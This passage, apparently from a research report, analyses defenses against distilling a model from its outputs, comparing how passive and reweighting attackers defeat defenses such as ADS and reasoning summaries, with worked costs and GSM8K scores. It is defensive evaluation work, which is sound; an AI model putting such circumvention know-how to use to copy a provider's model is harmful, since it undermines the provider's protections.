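A skeptic could say that this reporting is pointless because a strong enough attacker will defeat any defense. There is some precedent for this view. Libon and colleagues mention the subtle changes artists make to their images to keep AI models from imitating them, a defense that researchers also broke with stronger attacks. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* argues that changes to individual replies probably can't prevent distillation, because a researcher and a distiller may ask for the same proof and need the same steps.

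Even if that is right, the tests can help a provider avoid wasting money. A provider that saw only the passive results might choose ADS over the faster Product-of-Experts for extra protection that a reweighting attacker would remove.

Attackers also have limited budgets and different goals, so the report should state the cheapest way for each attacker to reach a target score with and without the defense. In the worked example, if the target is 45% on GSM8K, ADS stops the passive copier, who ends at 34%, but not the reweighting attacker, who reaches 51.5%. If the target is 55%, both fall short on average, though three runs are too few to be sure about the reweighting attacker.

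The difference in cost between those two attackers depends on the subject. The 2,246 worked solutions used for weighting are included free with GSM8K, but the same number of legal memos, at $50 each, would cost about $112,000. The same defense could therefore be easy to defeat in one field and a serious obstacle in another, unless a much smaller set of examples works as well.

Some defenses create obstacles too small to matter. If a short clean-up script can defeat a defense, that defense mainly stops attackers who don't inspect their data. Providing only summaries of a model's reasoning forces the attacker to rebuild the missing steps, but according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, this takes few resources, certainly compared with reinforcement learning.

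Suppose a defense doubles the number of calls an attacker needs. The small attacker who wanted long reasoning would pay $12,000 instead of $6,000, still far less than the $50,000 experts would charge to write 1,000 solutions. Hiring experts would be cheaper only if the defense raised the cost of the calls more than eightfold. For the coding-agent campaign priced earlier, doubling the calls would add about $4 million, which a large company might well accept. This defense would stop neither attacker, and the provider would do better to spend the money on detecting attackers' accounts.
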